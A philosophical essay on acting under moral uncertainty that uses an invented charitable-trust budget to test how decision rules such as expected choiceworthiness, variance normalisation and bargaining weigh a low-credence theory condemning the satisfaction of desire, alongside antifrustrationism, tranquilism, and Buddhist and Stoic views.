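# How much say a small moral theory that condemns satisfying desire should have: moral parliaments and bargaining

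## Acting when unsure which moral theory is true

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what morality requires, rather than about the facts. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) opens with someone who has £20 to spare. She knows the money could buy either a pleasant dinner out or four bed nets that protect eight children from malaria for two years, but she doesn't know whether she has a duty to buy the nets. Philosophers who study moral uncertainty ask what she should do while she is still unsure, given how likely she thinks each answer is.

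One such doubt concerns desire. On a desire-fulfilment theory, it is good for people to get what they want. On a desire-denying theory, the fact that someone wants a thing does not in itself count in favour of their getting it. On the harshest kind of desire-denying theory, a desire-condemning theory, satisfying desire is bad. A person may find a desire-condemning theory improbable but be unable to rule it out. How much should it influence what she does?

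According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, seventeenth-century Jansenists held that one must avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong, while Jesuits allowed an act if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. Philosophers returned to the question of how to act under moral uncertainty in the late twentieth century, and the literature grew after Ted Lockhart's book on it in 2000. Some, such as Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman, think there is no problem to solve because a person ought to act on the true moral principles, whatever she believes about them. That may be true in some sense of "ought", but it doesn't help someone who cannot find out which principles are true.

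### The basic terms

A person's credence in a moral theory is how probable she thinks it is, from 0 to 1. Choiceworthiness is how strongly a theory favours an option, as a number on that theory's own scale. Most of the methods below require an interval scale, like Celsius or Fahrenheit, where the zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary but it makes sense to say that one gap is twice another. Many moral views have no such scale. In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins (2025) gives the example of the Ten Commandments, which contain no measure of how much worse coveting is than working on the Sabbath.

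A Pareto improvement is a change that is better on at least one theory the person takes seriously and worse on none. Almost everyone in the debate wants a method that favors such changes. *Accounting for Context* (2026) sets out a weak version of this requirement, on which an option that ranks below another on every theory must also rank below it overall. The paper shows that certain methods break even this rule if the context of a decision can reset the credences to any values.

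### A trust with three programmes

Suppose a charitable trust has a fixed budget and can spend it on granting people's wishes, on freeing people from craving, or on relieving pain. Let *g*, *q* and *r* be the shares of the budget that go to wishes, craving and pain, so that *g* + *q* + *r* = 1. The trustees have credence 0.9 in a desire-fulfilment theory, F, and credence 0.1 in a desire-condemning theory, D. A plan's choiceworthiness is:

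- on F: 10*g* − 10*q* + 3*r*
- on D: −10*g* + 10*q* + 3*r*

So F and D are exactly opposed about wishes and craving, but they agree that relieving pain is moderately good. The trust is an invented example with round figures, and none of the arithmetic about it comes from published work.

The case already contains a Pareto improvement. If the trustees split the money equally between wishes and craving, the two programmes cancel out and the plan scores 0 on both theories. If they spend everything on pain relief, the plan scores 3 on both. More generally, moving equal sums from wishes and craving into pain relief raises the score of any plan that funds both, on F and on D.

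### Acting on the likeliest theory

The simplest rule, called My Favourite Theory, is to act on whichever theory has the highest credence and ignore the rest. Trustees who follow it give the whole budget to wishes, and would do so even if their credence in D were 0.49.

A defect of My Favourite Theory is that splitting a theory into versions can change the rule's verdict. Suppose the trustees notice that F is a family of ten theories, which they find equally likely and which differ over, say, whether the wishes of the dead count. Each version now has credence 0.09, so D, at 0.1, becomes the favourite and the whole budget goes to freeing people from craving. Yet the trustees are no less confident that it is good for people to get what they want. MacAskill and colleagues make this objection with the example of a person who has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism,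 the view that benefits to the worse-off count for more. Under My Favourite Theory she acts on utilitarianism, even where it conflicts with all 98 of the others.

One can repair this by choosing the option most likely to be right, adding up credence across all the theories that permit it. But neither rule takes account of how much is at stake. Both favour an act with a 49% chance of being an atrocity over one with a 51% chance of being slightly wrong, though the second looks better. Johan Gustafsson, who co-wrote the main defence of My Favourite Theory, has since given it up for another reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that a person who follows this rule through a series of choices can end up with a sequence that is worse in expectation than another open to her, on every theory she gives any credence to.

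### Averaging over the theories

The usual alternative takes stakes into account. The expected choiceworthiness of an option is the average of its scores on the different theories, weighted by credence:

EC(*A*) = *p*₁ × CW₁(*A*) + *p*₂ × CW₂(*A*) + …

Here *p*₁ is the credence in theory 1, and CW₁(*A*) is the choiceworthiness of option *A* under that theory. The standard rule is to pick the option with the highest total.

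Makins gives the example of a lottery winner who has credence 0.4 in an impartial theory that scores giving the money to a malaria charity at 1,000 and giving it to family at 10. She has credence 0.6 in a theory of family obligation that scores the charity at 40 and the family at 60. The charity's expected choiceworthiness is 0.4 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 40 = 424, and the family's is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 60 = 40. She therefore gives to the charity, although she thinks the theory of family obligation is more likely to be true. The rule is attractive because it lets a less probable theory decide the choice when that theory sees more at stake, but this also causes problems.

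For the trust, taking the scores at face value:

0.9 × (10*g* − 10*q* + 3*r*) + 0.1 × (−10*g* + 10*q* + 3*r*) = 8*g* − 8*q* + 3*r*

Each unit of budget is worth 8 on wishes, 3 on pain relief and −8 on craving. The trustees therefore give the whole budget to wishes, as they would under My Favourite Theory. Because the formula is a straight sum, dividing the money is never better than giving it all to the best programme, though it is equally good to divide it between two programmes that tie for best.

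Now multiply all of D's scores by some positive number *k*. On D itself nothing has changed. The order of the plans is the same, and so are the relative sizes of the gaps between them. But the expected choiceworthiness becomes

(9 − *k*)*g* + (*k* − 9)*q* + (2.7 + 0.3*k*)*r*

and the budget moves.

| *k* | All to wishes | All to craving | All to pain relief | Where the money goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
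| 1 | 8 | −8 | 3 | wishes |
| 5 | 4 | −4 | 4.2 | pain relief |
| 10 | −1 | 1 | 5.7 | pain relief |
| 17 | −8 | 8 | 7.8 | craving |

Pain relief overtakes wishes when 2.7 + 0.3*k* exceeds 9 − *k*, which happens at *k* ≈ 4.8. Craving overtakes pain relief when *k* − 9 exceeds 2.7 + 0.3*k*, at *k* ≈ 16.7. Below 4.8, the trustees choose as they would if they considered only F. Above 16.7, they choose as they would if they considered only D, even though their credence in F is nine times as high. Lowering the credence in D raises the thresholds but doesn't remove them. At a credence of 0.01 in D, they are about 53 and 184.

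The result therefore depends on *k*, which neither theory specifies. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), a paper on training AI agents to act under several moral theories at once, illustrates the problem with two units of different sizes. If one theory's unit is the "util" and another's is the "micro-util", the second gets undue weight for no moral reason.

### Whether theories share a scale

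Sceptics think there is no right value of *k*. Edward Gracely and Brian Hedden, among others, hold that one cannot compare the size of a moral difference on one theory with its size on another. MacAskill and colleagues, who are not sceptics, give an ordinary example that sceptics can use. Utilitarianism and prioritarianism are closely related, and both imply that saving two identical lives is twice as good as saving one, yet a saved life cannot serve as a common unit between them. In the example, a drug gives each patient nine more years, and a prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length. For patients aged 16, saving a second life is worth √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian and 9 to the utilitarian, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian ones. For patients aged 64, the same method gives an exchange rate nearly twice as high.

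Hedden adds that a natural-looking scale can give absurd results. Suppose someone is unsure whether to care about total or average happiness, and treats a unit of each as equal. She can raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion, but doing so would halve average happiness. To maximize expected choiceworthiness, she should do it unless she is more than 99.9999999916% sure that average happiness is what matters.

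But people do seem to compare across moral theories all the time. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of someone who used to think stealing from big corporations was mildly wrong and now thinks it outrageous. This description makes sense, and it compares how wrong the same act is on two moral views. Similarly, if two utilitarians disagree only about whether animals count, it would be perverse to insist that human welfare might matter a thousand times more on one view than on the other. Where theories overlap like this, the overlap can provide a common scale.

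F and D both value pain relief. If a unit of it is equally valuable whichever theory is true, *k* is 1 and D has no effect on the budget. But the trustees needn't assume this. On some versions of D, craving might spoil every life it touches, and everything in life, including pain, might matter more than it does on F. MacAskill and colleagues hold that a theory with all its scores multiplied by *k* is a different theory from the original, so finding the right *k* means deciding how to divide one's credence among the versions. This makes the question intelligible but not much easier. Suppose the trustees put 0.09 of their credence in a mild D with *k* = 1 and 0.01 in a severe D with *k* = 100. The average *k* is then 10.9, and the entire budget goes to pain relief because of the severe D, which they think is 99% likely to be false.

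Makins would drop the search for a shared moral scale and have the decision-maker ask herself, "how much do I desire this option, supposing this theory is true?" All the answers come from one person, so they should be comparable. The method is an odd fit for D, because it uses the strength of someone's desires to measure the importance of a theory that condemns satisfying desire. This isn't a contradiction, since Makins's account is about what is rational for an agent, while D is about what is good. But a trustee who cares little about being moral would end up with a small *k*, and someone who wanted to know how much weight D deserves may feel that this answers a different question.

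### Giving every theory an equal say

If we can't find a scale, perhaps we can impose a fair one. Lockhart proposed treating the best available option as equally good on every theory, and the worst as equally bad. To do this, we stretch or shrink each theory's scores until they all have the same range. The trust's plans score from −10 to 10 on F, a range of 20. On D, once the scores are multiplied by *k*, the range is 20*k*. Making the ranges equal brings *k* back to 1, and all the money goes to wishes.

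The result depends on which plans are available. Suppose the trustees' credence in D is 0.4 instead of 0.1. With all three programmes open, the ranges match at *k* = 1, a unit of budget is worth 2 on wishes and 3 on pain relief, and the trustees fund pain relief. Suppose the law then forbids the craving programme, which they weren't going to fund anyway. With only wishes and pain relief left, the range shrinks to 7 on F and 13 on D. To equalise the ranges, the trustees must multiply D's scores by 7/13. Wishes are then worth about 3.8 and pain relief about 2.4, so they fund wishes instead. Andrew Sepielli raised the underlying objection against Lockhart, that the same trade-off between the same two theories comes out differently from one choice to the next, and that a person can be led through a series of decisions that is worse on every theory she takes seriously. One could equalise ranges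 over all possible choices instead, but a theory with no upper limit on value, such as classical utilitarianism, has no range to equalise.

Equal ranges also bias the result toward theories that sort acts into only two categories. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone with 99% credence in a utilitarianism whose worst case is forcing 10 billion people to live in agony, and 1% credence in an absolutist theory on which every act is either fine or forbidden. Equal ranges make any forbidden act, such as a lie, as bad as that worst case. So she may not lie to a murderer to save her family, and the lie would be forbidden even if her credence in absolutism were 0.000001%.

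They prefer to equalise variance, the average squared distance of a theory's scores from their mean. One of their arguments starts from a theory on which all options tie. Such a theory has no influence, so they measure any other theory's influence by how far its scores are from a tie, which is their standard deviation. In the trust, equalising variance gives the same answer as equalising range. The three single-programme plans score 10, −10 and 3 on F and −10, 10 and 3 on D, so the variances are equal at *k* = 1. The method's weakness is that someone must decide which options to include and how much weight to give each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt that there is a non-arbitrary way to do this when there are infinitely many possible options.

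MacAskill and colleagues recommend equalising theories' variance only where the theories have no common scale. Where they do have one, equalising distorts it. If animals count morally, more is at stake than if only humans do, and a method that gives both views the same spread loses that difference. We owe fairness to people, and a theory can't be wronged by being outweighed in a calculation. Even with an "equal say" in the trust, meaning a weight in proportion to its credence, D doesn't change where any of the money goes.

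### The analogy with ordinary risk

The main argument for averaging across moral theories is that we handle every other kind of uncertainty this way. People who don't know whether it will rain, or who will win an election, weigh outcomes by their probabilities, and MacAskill and colleagues see no reason to treat moral doubt differently. It doesn't seem to matter that moral truths are necessary truths. The thousandth digit of π is also a necessary truth, and someone who hasn't worked it out should still pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the digit is 7. The best example from MacAskill and colleagues is a diner called Sophie, who is sure it would be wrong to eat chicken if chickens are persons but isn't sure whether they are. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about which experiences make a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different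 rules, she might need to find out which she had before deciding what to eat, and that seems bizarre.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, offer replies that they present as reasons for doubt, not as fatal objections. One is that ordinary risks come with a shared measure, such as dollars for gamblers or points for football coaches, whereas it is controversial whether moral theories have any common unit. They also think that a person torn between moral theories should look for a good compromise, whereas expected choiceworthiness is a rule for picking good gambles.

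The last reply from Kaczmarek and colleagues concerns charity. Jane has a fortune to give away. She has credence 0.6 in a theory on which a dollar for deworming children is worth five times a dollar for soup kitchens, and credence 0.4 in a theory on which the ratio is reversed. If she gives *d* per cent to deworming and the rest to soup kitchens, her expected choiceworthiness is 0.6 × (100 + 4*d*) + 0.4 × (500 − 4*d*) = 260 + 0.8*d*. This rises with *d*, so she maximises it by giving everything to deworming. Kaczmarek and colleagues think she should instead give 60 per cent to deworming and 40 per cent to soup kitchens. They call this principle Proportionality and note that large donors already follow something like it. The example won't persuade readers who don't share the intuition that Jane should split the money, and a defender of averaging can say that donors who split are making a mistake.

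The reply about scales seems the strongest of the three. Sophie's case works because both her doubts bear on one question, how bad it is to eat a chicken, and she has a rough idea of the answer if chickens are persons. The trustees have no such idea of how F and D compare, so the analogy would help them only if they already knew *k*. The idea of compromise has led some philosophers to model the theories as delegates in a parliament or as parties to a bargain.

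### Fanaticism

Fanaticism is letting a theory with very low credence dictate decisions because it assigns them enormous stakes. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a firefighting robot. The robot can go to a room on the right, where one person has collapsed, or to a room on the left, where there is a 50% chance of finding four. It has credence 0.99 in a utilitarian theory that scores left −1 and right −2, and credence 0.01 in a theory of absolute duties that scores left −10,000 and right −1,000. The expected scores are −100.99 for left and −11.98 for right, so the robot goes right, even though it has 99% credence in a theory that favors left.

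Szabo and colleagues prove that maximising expected choiceworthiness is, by their definition, as fanatical as a rule can be. One replacement they suggest is to pick the option with the highest median score, weighting each theory by its credence, and they prove that this rule is not fanatical at all. With only two theories, though, the median is always the score on the more credible one, so the rule gives the same answer as My Favourite Theory. Trustees who adopted it would fund wishes at every value of *k*.

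The standard rule stops working when the stakes are infinite. If lying is infinitely wrong on some theory, any credence in that theory gives lying to save ten lives an expected choiceworthiness of minus infinity, so the rule forbids it. But we presumably also have some credence in a theory on which not saving them is infinitely wrong, so the expected choiceworthiness of letting them die is minus infinity too. MacAskill and colleagues admit this. Their main defence is that the same problem arises under ordinary uncertainty for anyone who gives some small probability to an infinitely good heaven, and that whatever solves it there will probably solve it here.

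Every available solution seems to have a serious drawback. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and the chance of getting it by 0.999, so each looks well worth taking. But after 50,000 swaps, the chance of getting anything is below one in 10²¹.

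Someone who accepts the whole series is reckless, meaning she will trade any sure good for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough prize. To avoid that, she must at some point refuse a slightly riskier ticket however large its prize, which Beckstead and Thomas call timidity, or else say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first, which makes "better than" intransitive. Timidity has ugly consequences too. If the value of saving lives has a ceiling, then near the ceiling it is better to save some number of lives with probability *p* than any larger number with probability 0.99*p*. Ignoring small probabilities faces the same problem as My Favourite Theory, since one can divide almost any possibility into pieces small enough to ignore. But recklessness is no more comfortable, since reckless people will prefer any chance of an infinite prize,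 however remote, to any certain finite good.

Moral uncertainty makes it harder to stay timid. Beckstead and Thomas consider a person who ranks gambles by expected utility, takes seriously only theories that do the same, and always respects those theories' unanimous verdicts. They show that her utility function must be a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions, with a positive weight on each. If even one theory puts no upper limit on the value of some good, the sum has no upper limit either, and she is reckless however little she believes that theory. They are open to reading this as an objection to using expected utility to handle moral uncertainty. A blog post written in response, *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), goes further and treats the whole formal apparatus as something one can set aside without being irrational when the values get huge.

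Ignoring very unlikely theories might work for devils and infinite heavens, but it doesn't help the trustees much, because their problem doesn't involve tiny probabilities or huge stakes. Their credence in D is one in ten, and the budget moves when *k* passes 4.8. Even if they ignore every theory with a credence below one in a million, they still have to decide whether satisfying a desire could be five times as bad on D as it is good on F.

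## Theories that deny desire its authority, and what each would ask for

So far D has only been a formula, but how bad satisfying a desire could be depends on why someone would think it bad. Philosophers have denied the authority of desire for quite different reasons, and some of these philosophers would fund the trust's wish programme as readily as a believer in F would.

*Preferences* (Fehige and Wessels 1998), a collection of essays on the role of desire in practical reasoning, has epigraphs from opposing sides of the dispute over desire's authority. William James held that any creature's demand, however slight, ought to be satisfied unless another creature's demand conflicts with it. John Rawls held that, in matters of justice, the strength of a desire is no argument for satisfying it, just as the strength of a belief is no argument for its truth.

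### The desire-fulfilment theory

According to the simplest form of the theory, which Heathwood (2014) sets out in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, it is good for people to get what they want and bad for them to want something that doesn't come about. The stronger the desire, the greater the benefit or harm. A desire is fulfilled when the thing wanted happens, whether or not the person feels fulfilled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of someone who longs for an Olympic gold medal and is tricked into thinking she has won it. She is no better off in that respect, because she hasn't won the medal.

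The desire theory is appealing because it seems impossible to benefit someone by giving her things she will never care about. It can also explain why friendship and knowledge seem good for everyone, since nearly everyone wants them. But people sometimes want things that will harm them. Heathwood discusses a man who badly wants a slice of cherry pie and doesn't know he has become allergic to cherries. Many desire theorists would count only the desires he would have if he knew the facts. Heathwood thinks the simple theory doesn't need this change, because although eating the pie is good for the man in itself, it will make him ill and so frustrate many of his other desires.

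Rawls's example of a gifted man whose aim in life is to count blades of grass is harder to deal with, because he might know all the facts and still want to count grass. A desire theorist can accept that his life goes well for him if he counts a lot of it. Anyone who finds that incredible may suspect that what matters is whether the thing wanted is worth having.

### Reasons that come from the object

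According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a tradition going back to Hume makes a person's reasons depend on her desires, so that she has a reason to drink hot chocolate only because of something she wants. T. M. Scanlon takes nearly the opposite view. In one sense of "desire", a person desires something when her attention keeps returning to considerations that seem to count in its favour. Any reason she has to drink the chocolate comes from those considerations, such as its taste and warmth, and her desire only draws her attention to them.

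Warren Quinn's best-known argument for a view of this kind, in *Putting Rationality in Its Place* (1993), concerns a man who is disposed to turn on every radio he finds switched off. He doesn't want to hear music or news, or to avoid silence. It is hard to believe that this disposition gives him any reason to turn on a radio. In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit argued that we can also have reasons without desires, since someone who doesn't care about a future period of agony still has a reason to avoid it.

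Defenders of desire can reply that Quinn's radio man may have only a tic, not a desire, if desiring something involves pleasure at the prospect, or something similar, as well as a disposition to bring it about. The simplest account requires only the disposition, which implies that a woman who tends to stutter desires to stutter. Parfit's case is harder to answer. Bernard Williams argued that a reason must be something a person could act on, and that only a link with her desires guarantees this. But it sounds wrong to tell someone facing agony that he has no reason to avoid it until he minds.

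On this view, the value of a wish the trust grants depends on what the wish is for. Let *w* be the average worth of the things people ask for, on a scale where every granted wish is worth 10 under F. The score is then *wg* + 3*r*, and removing a desire does not in itself raise or lower it. All the scores in this section are invented. If half the wishes are for things worth 10 and half are for things worth nothing, *w* is 5, and granting wishes is still a better use of money than pain relief.

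A trustee who held this view would therefore care less about the size of the wish programme than about which wishes it grants. She would want the trust to pay for a visit to a dying brother before a grass-counting expedition. When two wishes are equally strong and cost the same, choosing the worthier one is better on her view and makes no difference on F, so it is a Pareto improvement.

### A satisfied desire is no better than none

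Christoph Fehige presented antifrustrationism in a chapter of the Fehige and Wessels volume. On this view, an unfulfilled desire is bad, but a fulfilled one is no better than no desire at all. He imagines that someone paints the tree nearest the Sydney Opera House red, then gives a woman called Kate a pill that makes her want that tree to be red. Kate now has a new, fulfilled desire, but it seems that no one has done her a favour. Fehige concludes that "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences" (quoted in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism*).

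In a similar example from Parfit, an injection makes someone wake each morning with a strong desire for more of a drug that she can always get. Peter Singer compares the idea to a ledger. Creating a desire records a debt, and fulfilling the desire cancels it, which leaves the person where she began.

Brian Barry had already drawn the distinction this view needs, between satisfying a desire someone already has and giving her a new desire along with the thing that fulfils it. One can favour the first and be neutral about the second.

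To apply this to the trust, suppose that F counts a fulfilled want as 10 and everything else as 0, while antifrustrationism counts an unfulfilled want as −10 and everything else as 0. The effect of each intervention, compared with doing nothing, is then:

| Intervention | On F | On antifrustrationism |
|---|---|---|
| Grant a wish that would have gone unfulfilled | 10 | 10 |
| Remove a want that would have gone unfulfilled | 0 | 10 |
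| Remove a want that the person would have fulfilled | −10 | 0 |
| Create a want and fulfil it | 10 | 0 |
| Create a want and leave it unfulfilled | 0 | −10 |

An antifrustrationist values granting a wish and removing it equally, provided the wish would otherwise have gone unfulfilled. She does not object to the wish programme either. On F, the craving programme scores −10, which makes sense if it removes wants that people would have fulfilled. In that case, the trust's plans score 10*g* + 3*r* under antifrustrationism. If the programme instead treated people whose wants were hopeless, they would score 10*g* + 10*q* + 3*r*. In both cases, no plan scores higher than spending everything on wishes.

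The dispute is about new wants. Suppose the trust considers an advertising campaign that would create ten new wishes and bring in enough donations to grant six of them. On F this is a gain of 60, and on antifrustrationism it is a loss of 40. So an antifrustrationist trustee would ask the trust not to advertise, and might give up something else in return.

Antifrustrationism fits the definition of a desire-denying theory only loosely, and looks more like a disagreement among people who give desire moral weight than an attack on desire. On this theory, someone's wanting a thing counts in favour of ending her frustration, and giving her the thing is one way to do that. In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Zinke points out that people who want to maximise the satisfaction of preferences have the same choice between changing the facts to fit the preference and changing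 the preference to fit the facts, and thinks that changing the preference sometimes seems morally right. Most desire theorists also count frustration as bad, and on their version of F removing a hopeless want does some good. In their preface, Fehige and Wessels affirm that morality is essentially about welfare, and welfare about preferences.

But if fulfilled wants add nothing, as the theory holds, a life in which every wish came true would be no better than never having been born, and a life with a single disappointment would be worse than never having been born. Fehige accepts this, but few others will. It also seems good for someone to discover a hobby she comes to love, even though she felt no lack of it before. And a newborn baby who dies has missed something, although it had no wishes for its later life.

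*Attraction, Aversion, and Asymmetrical Desires* defends a position between Fehige's and the desire-fulfilment theory. Someone who dreads being covered in ants is much worse off if it happens, but if it doesn't, she is hardly better off than someone who never thought about ants. Someone who daydreams about being on television is much better off if it happens, and hardly worse off if it doesn't. The paper explains this by arguing that desire mixes two attitudes, attraction and aversion. Fulfilling an attraction is good, but failing to fulfil it isn't bad. Having an aversion come true is bad, but escaping it isn't good. Shelly Kagan had rejected a similar proposal because someone could be both attracted and averse to the same feature of a thing, which would make it both good and bad for her. The paper replies that this may simply happen, perhaps on a long car ride with an old friend one no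 longer has much in common with.

If this is right, antifrustrationism is true of dreads but not of hopes. The red tree example is also weaker than it seemed. If the pill made Kate dread a green tree, it did her no good, but if it made her delight in the thought of a red one, perhaps it did her some good. The trust should then avoid giving people new fears, but needn't worry as much about giving them new hopes.

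### Craving as the badness of a moment

In *Tranquilism*, Gloor (2017) turns an idea from Buddhism and Epicurus into a theory of the value of experience. On this theory, a moment is as good as it can be for someone if she has no craving to change it. A craving here is a felt need for one's present experience to be different, such as a smoker's need for a cigarette or the wish for a headache to stop. The stronger the craving, the worse the moment. Intense pleasure, meditative calm and absorption in a game are all perfect if free of craving.

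Gloor argues that the object of a craving doesn't matter. Someone at work longs to be at the beach, then forgets about it during an enjoyable conversation with a colleague. Nothing is wrong any more, even though she never got to the beach. Going there would have ended the craving just as well. Similarly, pain is bad because we crave its end. People with pain asymbolia report feeling pain without being bothered by it, and if that is accurate, there may be no reason to relieve their pain.

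In another of his examples, someone lying comfortably in bed at three in the morning learns that she could have the most intense pleasure of her life if she walked through the cold for a minute, though she would remember nothing afterwards. Gloor thinks it perfectly fine to stay in bed. Many readers will agree but may still think she would miss something good, like someone who sleeps through a concert. The beach example has a similar weakness. It shows that a distraction can end an urge, but a hungry person can forget her hunger during a film and still need to eat.

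Many desires aren't bad under tranquilism. Gloor distinguishes cravings from reflection-based desires, such as wanting a university degree because it serves one's goals. He also says tranquilism isn't a complete moral theory and is compatible with views on which achieving life goals matters too. Suppose half the wishes the trust grants come with craving and the other half are calm. On tranquilism alone, granting the calm ones adds no value, so the trust's plans score 5*g* + 10*q* + 3*r*. A tranquilist would put the craving programme first, but would rather fund wishes than nothing.

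### Feeding craving and binding the will

Granting a wish is worse than doing nothing only if fulfilling the desire does harm, and some Buddhist texts suggest how it might. According to the discourse traditionally regarded as the Buddha's first, suffering originates in craving, which leads to renewed existence, and suffering ends when craving ends. In the *Māgandiya Sutta*, the Buddha compares people who indulge in sensual pleasure to a leper who scratches his sores and scorches them over burning coals. The leper gets some relief, but his sores get worse, just as people's cravings grow the more they indulge them.

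Schopenhauer reaches a similar conclusion in *The World as Will and Representation* (1818). He argues that all willing comes from lack and is therefore a kind of suffering. For every wish that is fulfilled, at least ten are not, and a fulfilled wish soon gives way to a new one. He compares satisfaction to the alms that keep a beggar alive today so that his misery can continue tomorrow. In his view, we find release only when we stop willing altogether.

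Suppose we add to antifrustrationism the assumption that each granted wish creates *m* new wants that go unfulfilled. Granting a wish then removes one frustration and adds *m*, for a total of 10 − 10*m*. If *m* is below 1, granting wishes still does good. At *m* = 2 the total is −10, the same as for wishes on D. The craving programme should then score at least 10, its figure on D, because removing a want that someone would have fulfilled also prevents the wants that would have followed.

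So two people with the same values could disagree about the wish programme because one thinks *m* is 0.5 and the other thinks it is 2. Their dispute would be about psychology. The value of *m* surely varies by desire. It may well be above 1 for cigarettes, but that is hard to believe for seeing a brother before he dies. If the trustees' credence in D is really a belief that *m* is high, they can treat it as an ordinary empirical doubt and investigate it. The problem of moral uncertainty remains for the part of their credence that goes to a stricter view, on which a fulfilled craving is bad even if it leads to nothing further, because it binds the person more tightly to her own will.

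The Stoics objected to the judgements behind desire. In the *Enchiridion*, Epictetus advises his students to give up desire entirely for now, because anyone who desires what they can't control is bound to be disappointed. Health, money and reputation are externals, which a Stoic may reasonably prefer but should never regard as good. Getting them is harmless in itself, but believing that one needed them is harmful, and a trust that hands them out with ceremony might encourage that belief. The Stoics also regarded pain as an external, so a Stoic might score the plans −2*g* + 10*q* and use pain relief only to break ties.

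D, which counts it as bad to grant anyone's wish, is harsher than Buddhism, Stoicism or Schopenhauer. Buddhists and Stoics both approve of some kinds of wanting. Buddhist texts distinguish *taṇhā*, or craving, from *chanda*, the desire to act, which can be wholesome and which a person needs in order to practise. Diogenes Laertius reports that the Stoics contrasted appetite, an irrational reaching for something, with *boulēsis*, a rational wishing that even the sage has. Both teachings also mainly concern what a person should do about her own desires. Buddhists praise those who give food and medicine, and Schopenhauer based his ethics on compassion, so he would presumably have approved of giving alms to a beggar.

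The table gives each theory in turn the 0.1 credence that the trustees have given D, with F still at 0.9. The less likely theory's scores are multiplied by *k*. The last column gives the smallest *k* at which maximising expected choiceworthiness moves money away from wishes.

| Theory with credence 0.1 | Wishes | Craving | Pain relief | Money moves at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth of the object (*w* = 5) | 5 | 0 | 3 | never |
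| Antifrustrationism | 10 | 0 | 3 | never |
| Tranquilism | 5 | 10 | 3 | *k* = 36 |
| Stoic view | −2 | 10 | 0 | *k* = 15 |
| D | −10 | 10 | 3 | *k* ≈ 4.8 |

If antifrustrationism is the rival theory, the wish programme is worth 9 + *k* and pain relief 2.7 + 0.3*k*, so raising the stakes strengthens the case for wishes. A trustee could therefore think antifrustrationism enormously important and still leave the budget unchanged. If tranquilism is the rival, the craving programme eventually becomes the better choice as the stakes rise, because it is a better use of money. Granting a wish is a loss only under D and the Stoic view, so only these two truly conflict with F.

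### Whether the theories supply enough numbers

Bargaining methods need each theory to have its own interval scale, and the *Enchiridion* doesn't provide one. The usual way to build one is to ask about gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the basic result from decision theory that a large enough set of consistent choices between pairs of options determines how strongly someone prefers one thing to another. A believer in D can make such choices without craving any of the outcomes. She could be asked to choose between pain relief for certain and a gamble that gives the whole budget to the craving programme with probability *p*, and otherwise to wishes. If she is indifferent at *p* = 0.65, then on a scale where craving scores 10 and wishes −10, pain relief scores 0.65 × 10 − 0.35 × 10 = 3.

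The answers may depend on how the question is asked. In an experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people two bets with nearly the same expected value, about $4. Many chose one bet but then offered to pay more for the other. If a small change in the question can reverse people's preferences about money, it could presumably also change the score that a believer in D gives to pain relief.

For some of these theories, better questions wouldn't help. The Stoics thought virtue was the only good, and that no amount of health or comfort could make up for the smallest loss of it. Someone who chose on that basis would refuse to risk virtue for comfort at any odds, so no ordinary number could express the value of comfort to her. The function −2*g* + 10*q* avoids this problem by treating pain relief as worth nothing except in a tie. The Stoics also held that everyone short of perfect wisdom is equally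 unwise, and compared them to drowning men, who drown just as surely an arm's length below the surface as at the bottom. On that view, a programme that makes people somewhat less attached to money might achieve nothing at all. A programme that merely reduced craving might likewise achieve nothing in the eyes of a Buddhist who cared only about final liberation.

Tranquilism counts stronger cravings as worse, but it evaluates only individual moments. To rank budgets, one must also decide how to add up cravings across time and people, and whether many mild ones can outweigh one that is unbearable. The best possible score under antifrustrationism is zero, when nobody has an unfulfilled desire. This causes no trouble for bargaining, because going from −10 to 0 is a gain of 10 even for someone who thinks that nothing is positively good.

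Desire-fulfilment theories have gaps like these too, because they require comparing the strength of different people's desires, which is notoriously hard. The trust example gives D a usable scale, but a trustee with credence in actual Stoicism or Buddhism would have to invent part of the theory before anyone could bargain on its behalf.

### Whether bargaining is biased towards desire

In a moral parliament or a bargain, each theory has a delegate who tries to get as much of what she wants as possible. This seems to favour F. If satisfying desire is worthless, there seems to be no reason to care whether D's delegate gets what she wants. If it is bad, giving her a victory looks like an instance of what she condemns.

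The best reply is that a delegate's ranking is a judgement about which acts are better, and it needn't involve any craving. D's delegate ranks the craving programme above the wish programme because D implies that order, and she could do so calmly. The delegate is hypothetical, and the trustees give weight to her ranking because D might be true, not to make her happy.

This reply depends on what desire is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the action-based theory the most widely held, and in its more sophisticated form, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. In that sense the delegate has desires, as does anyone who acts on a moral view. If D condemned satisfying desires in this broad sense, a trustee who freed a thousand people from craving would also do something slightly bad, because she would satisfy her own desire to free them.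 This is consistent, since the good of freeing them could outweigh the bad of one satisfied desire, but it is an odd thing to believe, and few of D's sympathisers do. Gloor exempts desires that come from reflection, and Buddhists and Stoics allow wholesome or rational wanting.

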